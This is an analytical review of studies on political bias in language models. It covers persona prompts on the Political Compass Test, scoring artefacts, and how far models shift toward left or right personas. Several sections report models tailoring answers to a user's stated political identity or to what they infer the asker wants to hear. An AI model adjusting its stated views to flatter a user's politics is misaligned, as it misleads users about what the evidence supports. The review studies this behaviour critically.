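Wording may be part of the reason. "Left libertarian" is an established name for a political tradition, whereas "a left leaning libertarian" is a libertarian first and left-wing only by degree. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues found in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that the phrasing of a prompt can significantly change PCT scores, while standard generation settings have little effect, so the difference in wording could plausibly matter. But the studies' prompts may also have differed in other ways. A proper test would give the same models "left-wing", "socially liberal"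 and "libertarian" as separate labels.

The right label moved every model in the intended direction on both axes in both studies. The rightward shift is therefore the better-supported part of the finding, while it remains uncertain how small models respond to a left-wing persona.

### More right-wing than left-wing statements

The PCT may be biased, because more of its statements express right-wing views than left-wing ones. Törnberg and Schimmel coded all 62 and counted 36 that lean right, 20 that lean left and six with no clear political direction, such as one about astrology. Almost all of the imbalance is on the social axis, where 25 statements lean right and 10 lean left, compared with 11 and 10 on the economic axis.

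This matters because some survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and language models may do the same. Suppose a model answers "agree" to everything. In Törnberg and Schimmel's scoring, agreement earns one point to the right on a right-leaning statement and one point to the left on a left-leaning one. The model's average is

(36 − 20) / 62 = +0.26

on a scale from −2 to +2, so it looks mildly right-wing without having responded to the content at all. On the social statements alone, the average is (25 − 10) / 35 = +0.43, and on the economic ones it is (11 − 10) / 21 = +0.05. A habit of agreeing therefore makes a model look much more authoritarian but hardly more right-wing on economics.

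However, such a habit does not by itself make the shift to the right larger. If it is equally strong with and without a label, it raises both scores by the same amount, and subtracting one from the other removes it. It does affect how closely each persona seems to match its target.

A model might agree automatically with a fifth of the social statements and play its persona perfectly on the rest. On a scale from −1 to +1, its authoritarian persona would score 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.43 = +0.89, and its libertarian persona would score −0.8 + 0.2 × 0.43 = −0.71. The model would seem to play the authoritarian better, even though it follows both instructions equally well.

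The habit would affect displacement only if a label changed it, for example if playing an authoritarian made a model agree more readily in general. Even then, it could not explain the economic results. If all statements counted equally, switching from strongly disagreeing with every statement to strongly agreeing with every statement would move the economic score by about one point on the PCT's 20-point scale, whereas the large models moved by 4.67 to 5.55 points.

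The same change could move the social score by 8.6 points, so the social results are less certain. These limits are rough because the PCT's scoring of each statement is unpublished.

A label that made models agree more often could also explain an odd result in the four-model study, where "left libertarian" barely changed Llama's and Qwen's economic scores but raised their social scores. This is only a guess, because the study gives no agreement rates.

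Löhr and colleagues score the test so that constant agreement cancels out. They subtract the rate of disagreement from the rate of agreement for each set of statements, right-leaning and left-leaning, and halve the difference between the two results. A model that agrees with everything gets 1 on both and scores 0 overall. All eight models they tested still came out left-wing and libertarian.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) uses a balanced social axis and counts the share of statements on which a model's most common answer points toward its assigned quadrant. Random answers and constant agreement both score exactly 0.50. With no persona, its larger instruction-tuned models were also mostly left-libertarian. The PCT's imbalance therefore does not explain the left-leaning baseline, since it would push scores the other way if models tended to agree.

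### Rewording, other characters and GPT-5.1

For the revised version of the larger study, Bernardelle and colleagues repeated the baseline test with 20,000 of the characters, using different prompts. They changed the order of the four answer options and tried three rewordings of the instruction, which asked for an opinion, asked which position the persona would most likely take, or began with "You are". Larger models gave more stable results than small ones when the options changed order, but not when the instruction changed. Rewording largely preserved the differences between models in how widely their characters spread across the compass.

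The team also tested 20,000 characters from another synthetic collection, Nemotron-Personas-USA. Most of these again fell in the left-libertarian region, though their positions were more spread out in the larger models.

None of these checks included a political label. They support the finding that unlabelled characters lean left, but they do not show that the asymmetry between labels would hold if the labels were reworded. The change of labels between the two studies comes closest to testing this, and the small models' economic response to the left label did not hold when the labels changed.

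In a further check that did include the labels, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with reasoning switched off, 100 characters under the same three conditions. The right label moved the model visibly further than the left one. They treat this comparison as exploratory and report it only as a plot, but it suggests that the pattern is not confined to open-weight models.

### Personas without a compass label

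A character can shift a model's political position even without a political label. In the larger study, characters connected with business were to the economic right of the average character, and those connected with history were to the left. These differences came mainly from a limited set of statements, including ones about bottled drinking water and buying and selling land.

Some descriptions are already political, such as Bernardelle and colleagues' example of a socialist historian from Oxford. The baseline therefore includes political characters, and some of the added labels must have contradicted the description that followed.

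Löhr and colleagues used personas based on gender, ethnicity, nationality and language, and found large differences between models. With a white persona, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash moved 0.61 toward the economic right and 0.25 toward authoritarianism on a scale from −1 to +1. Llama 3.3 70B did not move with a male persona, and moved by less than 0.1 with a female or non-binary one. In Bernardelle and colleagues' study, the right-wing label moved the same Llama model by a quarter of the economic axis and a third of the social axis. The political words therefore probably caused this large shift, rather than playing a character as such.

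The language of the questions can have a larger effect than a persona. With the persona of a Czech-speaking person, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini moved 0.26 to the economic right and 0.35 toward authoritarianism. When it took the test in Czech, it moved 0.49 to the right and 0.57 toward authoritarianism.

*GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers with the positions of German parties, which are more concrete targets than the corners of a political compass. It found a left-green tendency in every model examined. Including a politician's identity in the prompt could steer the answers. The researchers were surprised to find no notable difference between prompts that said "I am" and "You are" followed by the politician's name, even though only "You are" assigns the model a role.

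They conclude that the models were adapting to their context, which they distinguish from sycophancy. Naming a politician also avoids the ambiguity of "libertarian", because the model can draw on what that person and their party stand for.

### Why this does not contradict the 2024 result

Bernardelle and colleagues did not compare models before and after preference training, so their results cannot confirm or refute Liu and colleagues' finding about its effect. The models they tested were also mostly newer, and all had already been trained to follow instructions.

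The tasks also require different things of a model. One PCT statement says that a same-sex couple in a stable relationship should not be excluded from adopting. A model playing an authoritarian only has to choose "strongly disagree", and the software prevents it from writing anything else. In the 2024 task, a model had to write a sentence opposing same-sex marriage, and it could write something vague or evasive. A model may therefore reliably choose the conservative answer but still argue for it poorly.

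In the same model, displacement can also be larger for one side while the success rate is higher for the other. Neither team measured both, so the number of models that show this pattern is unknown.

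## 2026: the politics of the person asking

Bernardelle and colleagues told each model which character to play. In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel assigned no character and changed only what the user revealed about themselves. They tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.

The models first answered 1,643 questions from the PCT, from a Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types, and from the Pew polls behind OpinionQA. They then answered both quizzes again, along with the 500 poll questions that most divide Democrats and Republicans, under six conditions. In all, they gave 30,990 responses.

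All six conditions used the same questions. In five of them, a sentence before the questions identified the asker as a progressive Democrat, a conservative Republican, a university researcher auditing AI, or a researcher at one of two think tanks, the progressive Center for American Progress or the conservative Heritage Foundation. The sixth had no such sentence.

For each poll question, the researchers checked whether the model's answer was closer to those of actual Democrats or Republicans. The ranges below cover the six models.

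| Who is asking | Share of the 500 questions answered closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Introducing the asker as a university researcher changed no model's share by more than five points, so an introduction alone does not push answers to the right. On the Political Compass Test (PCT), too, a conservative asker shifted answers to the right. On a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to +0.47 and DeepSeek-R1 from −1.26 to +0.73. Only GPT-4o stayed on the left, moving from −1.12 to −0.50. The PCT has more right-leaning than left-leaning statements, but this cannot explain the results on the poll questions.

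An informal earlier test, *Evaluating LLaMA 3 for political sycophancy*, produced hints that Llama 3 adjusted more to Republican views, but its author wanted a larger dataset before drawing a conclusion.

### The eightfold ratio

Törnberg and Schimmel also measured the size of the shifts with the Wasserstein distance, scaled so that 0 is a perfect match with a group's answers and 1 is the greatest possible distance. A conservative asker brought the answers 0.081 closer to Republicans on average, and a progressive asker brought them 0.010 closer to Democrats. They report that the rightward shift was 8.0 times the leftward one, based on the unrounded figures.

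The rightward shift was larger than the leftward shift in all six models, but the ratio between them is unstable because the leftward shift is so close to zero. When the researchers measured both shifts by the distance from Democrats alone, a statistical model of the individual answers gave a ratio of about 13. When they averaged four runs of the poll questions, the leftward shift was 0.000, so the ratio had no meaningful value. The rightward shift hardly changed, from 0.148 in the first run to 0.150 in the average.

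When the asker was progressive, the share of Democratic-leaning answers rose by 10 to 17 points, but the answers barely moved closer to Democrats. An answer counts as Democratic-leaning if it is closer to Democrats than to Republicans, so it can become one by moving away from Republicans.

The distance also could not have reached zero in the main experiment on questions where Democrats disagree, because the models gave only one answer per question. If 80% of Democrats answer yes to a yes-or-no question, a model that answers yes is still 0.2 away from them, and no single answer is closer.

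### How much room each asker left

The shares in the first table allow a rough correction for the models' starting point, which the study does not make. At the midpoints of the ranges, the models began at 73.5%. A progressive asker moved them 15.5 points, or 58% of the 26.5 points available on the Democratic side. A conservative asker moved them 45 points, or 61% of the 73.5 available on the Republican side. With this correction, the asymmetry almost disappears.

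Midpoints can hide differences between models. Törnberg and Schimmel show each model's shares only in a chart, but they list its distance from Democrats on the 30 most partisan questions. The percentages in the next table were also calculated for this report from their data. They show how much of the available distance each model covered toward the left and the right, first with 0 and 1 as the ends of the scale and then with narrower ends.

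| Model | No introduction | Progressive asker | Conservative asker | Left / right, ends 0 and 1 | Left / right, ends 0.168 and 0.816 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.258 | 0.173 | 0.675 | 33% / 56% | 94% / 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.297 | 0.189 | 0.804 | 36% / 72% | 84% / 98% |
| GPT-4o | 0.276 | 0.188 | 0.645 | 32% / 51% | 81% / 68% |
| GPT-5 | 0.172 | 0.186 | 0.816 | −8% / 78% | no room / 100% |
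| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.313 | 0.222 | 0.653 | 29% / 49% | 63% / 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.216 | 0.168 | 0.748 | 22% / 68% | 100% / 89% |

On a scale from 0 to 1, every model covered a larger share of the available distance when moving right than when moving left. But 0 is a perfect match with Democrats, which a model that gives single answers can't reach. The narrower scale runs from the lowest to the highest distance that any of the models reached. On that scale, Claude, GPT-4o and Llama covered a larger share moving left, while DeepSeek and Gemini covered a larger share moving right. GPT-5 started so close to the lower end that its leftward share isn't meaningful.

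The true limits lie between these two assumptions. For the six models together, the shares are 27% to the left and 63% to the right with the wide ends, and 77% to the left and 84% to the right with the narrow ones. The conservative asker's advantage is therefore between about 1.1 and 2.4 times, instead of eight. Researchers could use the poll data to calculate the real limits for each question and settle how much asymmetry remains.

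Even when nobody has assigned a role, the models' answers shift because the models accommodate the person asking. Most of the difference between leftward and rightward shifts seems to come from where the models started.

### The correlation with baseline lean

Törnberg and Schimmel reject the alternative explanation that preference training taught the models to resist conservative cues, because models that leaned further left by default tended to shift further right for a conservative asker (a correlation of +0.80).

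Six models are too few to establish this. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.80 among six cases runs from about −0.03 to 0.98.

The calculation also makes a positive correlation more likely. A shift is the difference between the new position and the baseline, so the baseline is part of both quantities being compared. If the models' positions with a conservative asker were unrelated to their baselines, and both varied equally from model to model, the baseline lean would still correlate at 0.71 with the shift.

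The distances in the table above can be used to avoid this overlap. On those 30 questions, the correlation between a model's default closeness to Democrats and its rightward shift is 0.83, similar to the published figure. The correlation falls to 0.55 when the model's final position replaces the shift, and with six models that could easily be chance.

Even a well-established correlation would not show that models are more willing to please conservatives. A model that moves the same fraction of the available distance toward every asker's politics would also move further right the further left it starts. The researchers say they would expect the same correlation if there were a limit on how far left the models could go.

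### Which answer does the asker want?

A progressive introduction might also change little because the models already assume the asker is progressive. To test this, Törnberg and Schimmel took the 30 most partisan questions and had each model name the option that "the person asking this question wants to hear" before giving its own answer. For each question, they counted the option as Democratic if its support among Democrats exceeded its support among Republicans by the widest margin in the poll data.

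| Who is asking | Models named the Democratic option |
|---|---|
| A progressive Democrat | 87% |
| Nobody in particular | 75% |
| A conservative Republican | 19% |

When the prompt included no introduction, the models named the Republican option only 11% of the time. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models to describe the likely asker, and 94% of the 353 usable descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure. Most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. Törnberg and Schimmel infer that the models take a standard political test as coming from an academic who wants left-leaning answers, and that the measured left-wing baseline partly reflects an attempt to please that person.

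Their other results give this inference only limited support. The models rated the default asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), which is almost exactly the centre. The models may still have inferred that a centrist researcher wanted the Democratic answer, but the rating does not suggest that they classed the asker as left-wing.

The researchers also tried three askers with no stated politics. If the models leaned left to please an academic, they should have moved toward the centre for someone else. A student doing homework made almost no difference. An "ordinary American" and a retiree increased the average distance from Democrats by 0.035 and 0.032, compared with 0.469 for a conservative Republican. The ordinary American had a larger effect on GPT-5, increasing its distance from 0.172 to 0.315. Assumptions about the asker may account for a noticeable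 part of GPT-5's baseline, but probably only a small part for most of the other models.

The models also named the option they thought the asker wanted in the same reply as their own answer, so a model that favours the Democratic option may assume that the asker wants it too. The researchers treat these reports as evidence of how models respond to a prompt, and do not claim that the reports reveal the process behind the answers.

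### A cue or an instruction?

Törnberg and Schimmel give two reasons to think models do not simply treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to give a conservative view.

Their first reason is the 75% figure, since the models named the Democratic option as the one the asker wanted even though nothing in the prompt asked for it. This shows that a model can form an expectation without an instruction, but not that the conservative introduction works by changing that expectation, because a model that took the introduction as an instruction would also say that the asker wanted the Republican option.

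Their second reason is the correlation of +0.80. They argue that if models were purely following instructions, the most left-leaning ones should resist a conservative cue. But a model that purely followed instructions would end up in a conservative position wherever it started, so this explanation also predicts that the most left-leaning models would move furthest.

The think-tank conditions are better evidence, though the researchers do not use them for this argument. The prompt "I'm a researcher at the Heritage Foundation studying policy attitudes" identifies the asker's employer but includes no request for a conservative answer. It still moved the answers to the right, though less than an explicit party identity did. The progressive think tank changed the answers little. The rightward shift is hard to explain as obedience to an instruction. A more direct test would also ask the model for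 its own view regardless of the asker's politics.

The case against instruction-following as the only explanation is therefore reasonable, but how much each process contributes is still unknown.

### Identity and opinion as separate cues

People often reveal their politics by arguing a point. In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur found that models consistently changed their answers to match a user's political argument. This finding doesn't settle whether models also change their answers when a user states a political identity without making an argument.

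*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, August 2026) tested the effects of identity and opinion separately. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write 450 policy dilemmas, each with a short news item that included evidence for both sides. In one item, low-wage workers' earnings rose by 20% after a city raised its minimum wage, but 12% of small businesses moved away.

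Thirteen models commented on each item under four conditions: with no information about the user, with the user's political identity, with the user's opinion, and with both. The identities came from nine groups in a Pew classification of Americans, ranging from the Progressive Left to Faith and Flag Conservatives. The opinions were first-person arguments, and for the opinion-only condition the researchers told GPT-4.1 to leave out any hint of who was speaking. A panel of three models, two of them among the thirteen tested, scored the replies from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

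All 13 models moved toward the user's identity even when the user had expressed no opinion. Most also moved toward a stated opinion, but the models that responded most to one cue tended to respond least to the other. The figures below are the gaps between each model's average scores for right-leaning and left-leaning users.

| Model | Gap from identity | Gap from opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
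| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi's negative figure means it moved away from the user's argument. Across the 13 models, the rankings by identity and by opinion had a correlation of −0.76. Kimi would appear resistant to accommodation in a test that used only stated opinions, although it was the model most affected by identity.

When users gave both an identity and an opinion, the average shift was 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model. The separate effects of the two would add up to 6.6 to 10.5 points. When the identity and the opinion conflicted, the identity sometimes had the larger effect. When a user described as a Committed Conservative argued a left-wing position, Kimi and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B both moved almost seven points to the right.

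Mentioning a political identity also left fewer visible signs in the replies than giving an opinion did. The judging models flagged 18% of replies as treating one side as the only defensible one when the user gave no cue, 30% when the user mentioned an identity, and 38% when the user gave an opinion. A user who has only mentioned their politics may therefore find it harder to notice that the answer has changed.

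The cues were not perfectly separated. The "identity" was a paragraph that included policy views, such as restrictions on abortion and a preference for military strength over diplomacy in the one for Faith and Flag Conservatives. The prompt also told the model that it was writing for this user, which some models may have taken as a request to tailor the reply.

The judges' scores are better for comparing conditions than for measuring how extreme a reply was. In one example, Llama called environmental rules "well-intentioned" and suggested a more balanced approach, yet the judges gave it +8.5, a score meant for replies that explicitly prioritise right-leaning values. Human ratings of 100 replies correlated with the judges' at 0.63.

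The left-right difference was much smaller than in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment. When prompts gave only the user's identity, the most responsive models moved up to 9.0 points right and 7.0 points left. These are maximum shifts, not averages, and Fu and colleagues warn that the judges' scale may be uneven. Even so, an eightfold ratio is not a general feature of how models respond to a user's politics. Free text may give a left-leaning model more room to move left than a poll question does.

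### "I am" and "You are"

Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five of the models, this time assigning a political persona to the model as well as the user. They used the same three descriptions for both: Outsider Left, Stressed Sideliners (a centrist group) and Faith and Flag Conservatives. They could then compare the effects of the model's persona and the user's in the same replies. The table shows how much of the variation in the left-right scores each persona explained.

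| Model | Model's assigned persona | User's identity | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.9% | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2% | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 20.7% | 13.1% | 4.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 11.2% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| o4-mini | 11.2% | 14.5% | 6.9% |

The assigned persona mattered four to five times as much as the user's identity for DeepSeek and Llama, but slightly less than the user's identity for Mistral and o4-mini. Which matters more seems to depend on the model, and this may help explain why *GermanPartiesQA* found no notable difference between "I am" and "You are" followed by a politician's name.

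The effects of the persona and the user were mostly additive. Having a persona explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user's identity or opinion moved the model. A model told to be a left-winger therefore starts further left, but a conservative user can still move it to the right by about as much as without the persona.

A result about "I am" cues therefore cannot be assumed to hold for "You are" personas. A model could respond strongly to a conservative user and only weakly to a conservative persona, or the reverse, so Törnberg and Schimmel's asymmetry does not confirm the one Bernardelle and colleagues found, even though both are toward the right. The published shares of variation also combine left and right, so they cannot show whether either cue works better for one side.

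### Accommodation in conversation

Two studies from September 2026 tested accommodation in other ways. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models invented user biographies before asking them questions from national election surveys. Every model with enough usable answers moved left for a user who called themselves liberal and right for one who called themselves conservative. The user's stated ideology affected the answers much more than race, gender, age or education did. Accommodation therefore extends to liberal users as well as conservative ones, although the sizes of the two shifts remain to be compared.

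In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) used scripted users who revealed their views through small talk, then asked a political question and pressed twice for an answer. Across 7,500 conversations with six systems, he also counted how often each system took a position. Törnberg and Schimmel had asked for a single option and excluded answers they could not read, so their results provide little information about refusals.

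All six systems accommodated users on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but they differed sharply on abortion. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took the user's side, whatever it was, while Google's Gemma 4 refused to take a position for anyone. Claude Opus 4.8 answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and answered almost nobody else, but its answers didn't move toward those users' views. xAI's Grok 4.3 moved toward conservative users' views and gave liberal users centrist answers.

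Grok's asymmetry was also new. The earlier Grok 3 had accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, and Timoneda reports that the average position stayed about the same between the two versions. The model's starting position is therefore unlikely to explain the change, even if it explains most of the difference in Törnberg and Schimmel's data. The comparison covers only one developer, but it shows that a new version of a model can start accommodating one side more than the other without a matching change in its average position.

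## 2026: frontier models and the effect of starting position

In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, models moved further for a conservative asker mainly because they started closer to Democrats. In July 2026, Bućan and colleagues offered the same explanation for assigned personas. They reported both how far the models moved and how much distance remained, so their figures can be used to test the explanation.

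The study tested seven commercial models in May 2026: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek-Chat v3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. Its twelve personas covered four directions (economic left, economic right, social libertarian and social authoritarian) at three intensities, with language ranging from hedged in the moderate versions to uncompromising in the extreme ones. The extreme "Revolutionary Economic Leftist", for example, treats all wealth as structural theft. Each model answered the 70 items ten times under each persona and ten times without one, for a total of 63,700 responses.

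The extreme personas are also slightly longer than the moderate ones, so the researchers checked whether length alone could move a model. A 228-word persona with no political content moved DeepSeek 3.9 points from its baseline, compared with an average of 37.8 points for the four extreme political personas.

### How much the persona explains

The persona accounted for 88% of the variation in scores on the economic axis and 93% on the society axis, which runs from tradition (0) to progress (100). The choice of model accounted for 2.5% and 0.7%, respectively. Sakhawat and colleagues had found that model identity explained over 90% of the variation, but they kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the test.

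The high share for personas is partly a result of the study's design, as Bućan and colleagues acknowledge. They wrote the personas to span the political range, so any model that adopts them will produce a wide spread of scores. The share would have been lower with only moderate personas.

They argue that the low share for models does not follow from the design, because a model with rigid safeguards would have raised it. This is only partly right, because the extreme personas increase the total variation, so the same differences between models make up a smaller share of it. Also, a model that ignored every persona and a model that swung equally far in both directions would both have average scores near the middle. Most of the difference between them would count as an interaction, meaning that the effect of a persona depends on the model. Interactions accounted for another 8% of the variation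 on the economic axis and 5% on the society axis.

Average displacement across the economic and society axes combined is better evidence that none of the seven models was rigid. It ranged from 24.0 points for DeepSeek to 33.3 for Kimi and Qwen.

### Two measures that disagree

The comparison of directions uses the most extreme version of each persona, averaged over the seven models.

| Persona | Displacement | Remaining distance |
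|---|---|---|
| Economic right | 51.97 | 11.48 |
| Economic left | 37.76 | 7.85 |
| Social authoritarian | 49.30 | 17.09 |
| Social libertarian | 25.50 | 27.27 |

The economic targets are the two ends of the economic axis, 100 for the left and 0 for the right. The reported results imply that the social targets are the two ends of the society axis, 100 (full progress) for the libertarian persona and 0 (full tradition) for the authoritarian.

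On economics, the right persona moved the models further, but the left persona brought them closer to its target.

Bućan and colleagues attribute the conflict to the models' starting positions. Without a persona, all seven models were on the progressive side of the society axis, and all but Grok were also on the economic left, so they had further to move when given a right-wing or authoritarian persona. The researchers conclude that the asymmetry comes from this difference in distance, not from models complying more readily with one side. They warn that earlier reports that models are easier to steer to the right may only reflect where the models started.

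If the explanation is right, a left-of-centre model that covers the same share of the distance in both directions should move further towards the right target but end closer to the left one, as in the invented example. In the table, only the economic personas fit this pattern. Among the social personas, the authoritarian one moved the models further than the libertarian one and also left them closer to its target, even though the models started on the progressive side.

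### What remains after correcting for the baseline

Shares of the available distance show how large this exception is. The published averages do not give the economic share directly, because they measure displacement on two axes and remaining distance on only one, but they do limit it to a narrow range.

The left persona moved the models to an average of 92.15 on the economic axis (100 − 7.85). Their average movement across both axes was 37.76 points, and movement along one axis cannot exceed that, so their average economic baseline was at least 54.4. The right persona moved them at most 51.97 points along the same axis, to 11.48, so that baseline was at most 63.5. The society figures, together with the fact that every model started on the progressive side, put the average society baseline between 50 and 66.4.

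The researchers also report results on the government axis, which runs from authority (0) to liberty (100). The models' average baseline was about 56. The authoritarian persona moved them 49.9 points toward authority, and the libertarian persona moved them 29.3 points toward liberty.

| Axis | Average baseline | Share covered by the left or libertarian persona | Share covered by the right or authoritarian persona |
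|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 54–63 | 79–83% | 79–82% |
| Society | 50–66 | 19–45% | 66–74% |
| Government | about 56 | 67% | 89% |

The starting-position explanation fits the results on the economic axis very well. The two shares differ by at most four points and are identical if the baseline was 59.4. These data give no reason to think the models complied more readily with an economic right-winger than with an economic left-winger.

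The explanation fails on the society axis. The libertarian and authoritarian personas would have covered equal shares only if the models had started at about 38.5, on the traditional side, and none of them started there. The comparison may be unfair, though, because a libertarian can want little interference from the state without wanting society to abandon its traditions. A model that stops well short of the progressive end may be playing the role correctly.

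The government axis avoids this problem because it measures what the social personas are mainly about. The models also started near its midpoint, which limits how much starting position can explain. If both personas had moved the models the same share of the distance to their respective ends of the axis, about 79%, the authoritarian shift would have been 44 points and the libertarian shift 35, a difference of 9. The actual difference was 21 points, so starting position accounts for a little under half of it.

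Bućan and colleagues take the government results to support their explanation because every persona moved the models in the intended direction. But models can move in the intended direction for both personas and still follow one more fully. Their conclusion that compliance does not differ is sound for the economic personas but overstated for the social ones.

Some possible reasons for the remaining difference have little to do with the models' politics. Each persona had only one wording, and the authoritarian text may be more forceful. It presents control as salvation and human nature as dangerous, sinful and weak. The authoritarian role may also call for more extreme answers, because someone who wants total control has a strong answer to almost every question about the state, while a libertarian may accept some of what the state does. The libertarian role may also be less clearly defined.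 Its pattern of shifts across the 70 items was less similar between models (an average correlation of 0.66) than the authoritarian pattern was (0.79), although smaller shifts tend to give noisier correlations.

Bernardelle and colleagues used combined labels, so their results could not show whether "right" or "authoritarian" mattered more. When Bućan and colleagues separated the two, the authoritarian persona had the advantage that starting position cannot explain, but the economic right-wing persona did not.

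### Neutral answers and the baseline

Neutral answers pull a model's score toward 50 on every axis, so its measured starting position does not always reflect a political view. Without a persona, models gave neutral answers 37.93% of the time on average, ranging from 6.4% for Gemini to 81.6% for Qwen. Qwen's baseline therefore mostly reflects its neutral answers.

The average rate fell to 1.92% under the most extreme economic-left persona and below 1% under the extreme social personas. A model that hedges more at baseline can therefore move further in any direction just by starting to take sides.

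Hedging could also hide a lean on the government axis, where the baseline looked nearly central. If the neutral answers were spread evenly over the questions, leaving them out would raise the baseline from about 56 to about 60. The authoritarian persona would then have covered 90% of the available distance and the libertarian persona 63%, making the difference between them slightly larger.

### Retreat under the most radical left persona

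More extreme instructions did not always produce more extreme answers. On the economic axis, five of the seven models (Gemini, Kimi, GPT-5, Qwen and Grok) scored further left under the middle version of the economic-left persona than under the most radical one. Across both axes combined, only Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok moved less under the radical version. Kimi and Qwen did not, because they moved further on the society axis even as they scored less far left on economics.

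The models gave too few neutral answers to explain the retreat. Bućan and colleagues suggest that safeguards may take effect at the extreme, or that a model already far to the left has little room to move further left. They also do not rule out the persona text or the questionnaire as the cause. For example, a revolutionary might reject a modest reform that an ordinary socialist would support, and the questionnaire would record that as a move to the right.

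They see the retreat as evidence against pure sycophancy, reasoning that a model that only mirrored its instructions would become more extreme with every step. That argument is weaker if the questionnaire cannot distinguish a revolutionary from a moderate.

The retreat also slightly affects the comparison of left and right, which understates how far left those five models could go because it uses the most extreme personas.

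### Refusals and the limits of forced choice

The main experiment required one of five answers to every question, so it could have hidden a tendency to refuse one side's persona. The researchers checked for this with a small pilot in which the model could answer "refuse" to any question. They tested only DeepSeek, with the extreme authoritarian, libertarian and economic-left personas. It refused 5 of 420 questions (1.19%), one under the authoritarian persona and four under the other two.

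Five refusals are too few to compare the personas, and the pilot did not include the economic right. DeepSeek may not represent the other models either, since it moved least in the main experiment. Claude refused a few times in two later pilots, but only when it had no persona. Only six of the responses still missing from the main experiment after one retry were refusals.

A low refusal rate on a questionnaire also does not show that a model would write a persuasive speech for the same persona. Bućan and colleagues say that forced choice may exaggerate how steerable models are, because it turns mixed or hesitant reasoning into a definite answer.

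In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) found another problem with fixed answers. They expanded a 20-question test of economic and personal freedom into 200 yes-or-no questions, on which "yes" always favoured freedom. To push a model left or right, they put example questions with left-wing or right-wing answers in the user's message. They then rewrote the test so that "no" favoured freedom.

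A model that responded to the political content should have reversed its answers and shown the same political shift. Most models instead shifted in the opposite direction, and more strongly than before. Only Gemma 2 2B, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano behaved as expected. The researchers suspect that the other models recognised the type of question from their training data. A change in how readily the models said "yes" would also produce this reversal, although the researchers had mixed "yes" and "no" among the examples to prevent this.

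Bianchi and colleagues report only the gap between left-primed and right-primed answers, so their results cannot show which direction is easier. The results do show that not all models are as controllable as the seven commercial models. Political instructions in the system prompt had little effect on most of the models Bianchi's team tested, many of which were small. Even Llama 3.3 70B hardly responded to the examples in English when the team combined both versions of the questions. The same model had moved five to seven points on the PCT when Bernardelle and colleagues used their right-authoritarian label.

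### Personas that combine the two axes

Bućan and colleagues specified only one direction in each of their main personas. In two further pilots, they combined an economic position with a social one, with personas including a left-wing authoritarian and a right-wing libertarian. Each model answered the questionnaire five times under each persona.

On the economic and society axes, all seven models ended 5.8 to 12.9 points nearer to their targets when the persona combined left with progress or right with tradition than when it had a less usual combination. On the economic and government axes, six of the seven came closer to the left-libertarian and right-authoritarian targets, while Grok showed almost no difference. Part of these differences may come from the questionnaire, because a single item can count toward more than one axis.

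Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini stayed fairly close to their baselines under these personas and had a much narrower range than the other models. GPT-5, Grok, Kimi and Qwen reached all four quadrants on the economic and government axes, so they could play a left-wing authoritarian when the test measured attitudes to authority directly.

The personas for the government axis did not mention tradition or progress, but they still changed the models' scores on the society axis. The right-wing authoritarian persona moved every model to the traditional side, while the left-wing authoritarian persona left every model on the progressive side, with scores above 60.

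### Moving toward a persona and agreeing with it

In September 2026, *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested all four combinations on the PCT, using eight open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. The researchers varied the language, prompt wording and option order across 300 configurations for each persona. They reported each model's coordinates and its directional agreement, the share of its answers that point toward the persona's side (50% by chance).

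A model's coordinate can move a long way while its answers still agree poorly with the persona. The coordinate is a weighted total of the answers, so stronger answers to some statements can shift it even if the model contradicts the persona on others.

The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored about 50% under every persona, so it showed no detectable response to the content. The next table gives the averages for the other seven models. The first figure in each cell is how often the answers already leaned in the persona's direction when the models had no persona.

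| Persona | Economic statements | Social statements |
|---|---|---|
| Left-libertarian | 62% → 70% | 63% → 79% |
| Right-authoritarian | 38% → 62% | 37% → 67% |
| Right-libertarian | 38% → 68% | 63% → 63% |
| Left-authoritarian | 62% → 74% | 37% → 48% |

In all seven models and on both axes, the right-authoritarian persona changed more answers than the left-libertarian one, but the models still agreed more often with the left-libertarian persona. A model can therefore shift further to the right than to the left, as in Bernardelle and colleagues' study, and still do better with left-wing personas, as Liu and colleagues had found in written statements from RLHF models.

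Starting position again explains much of the pattern. On the social statements, the left-libertarian persona covered 43% of the available distance to full agreement and the right-authoritarian 47%. A larger gap remained on the economic statements, where the left-libertarian covered 20% and the right-authoritarian 38%. The word "libertarian" might have pulled some economic answers to the right, but the left-authoritarian and right-libertarian personas also differed, at 32% and 49%.

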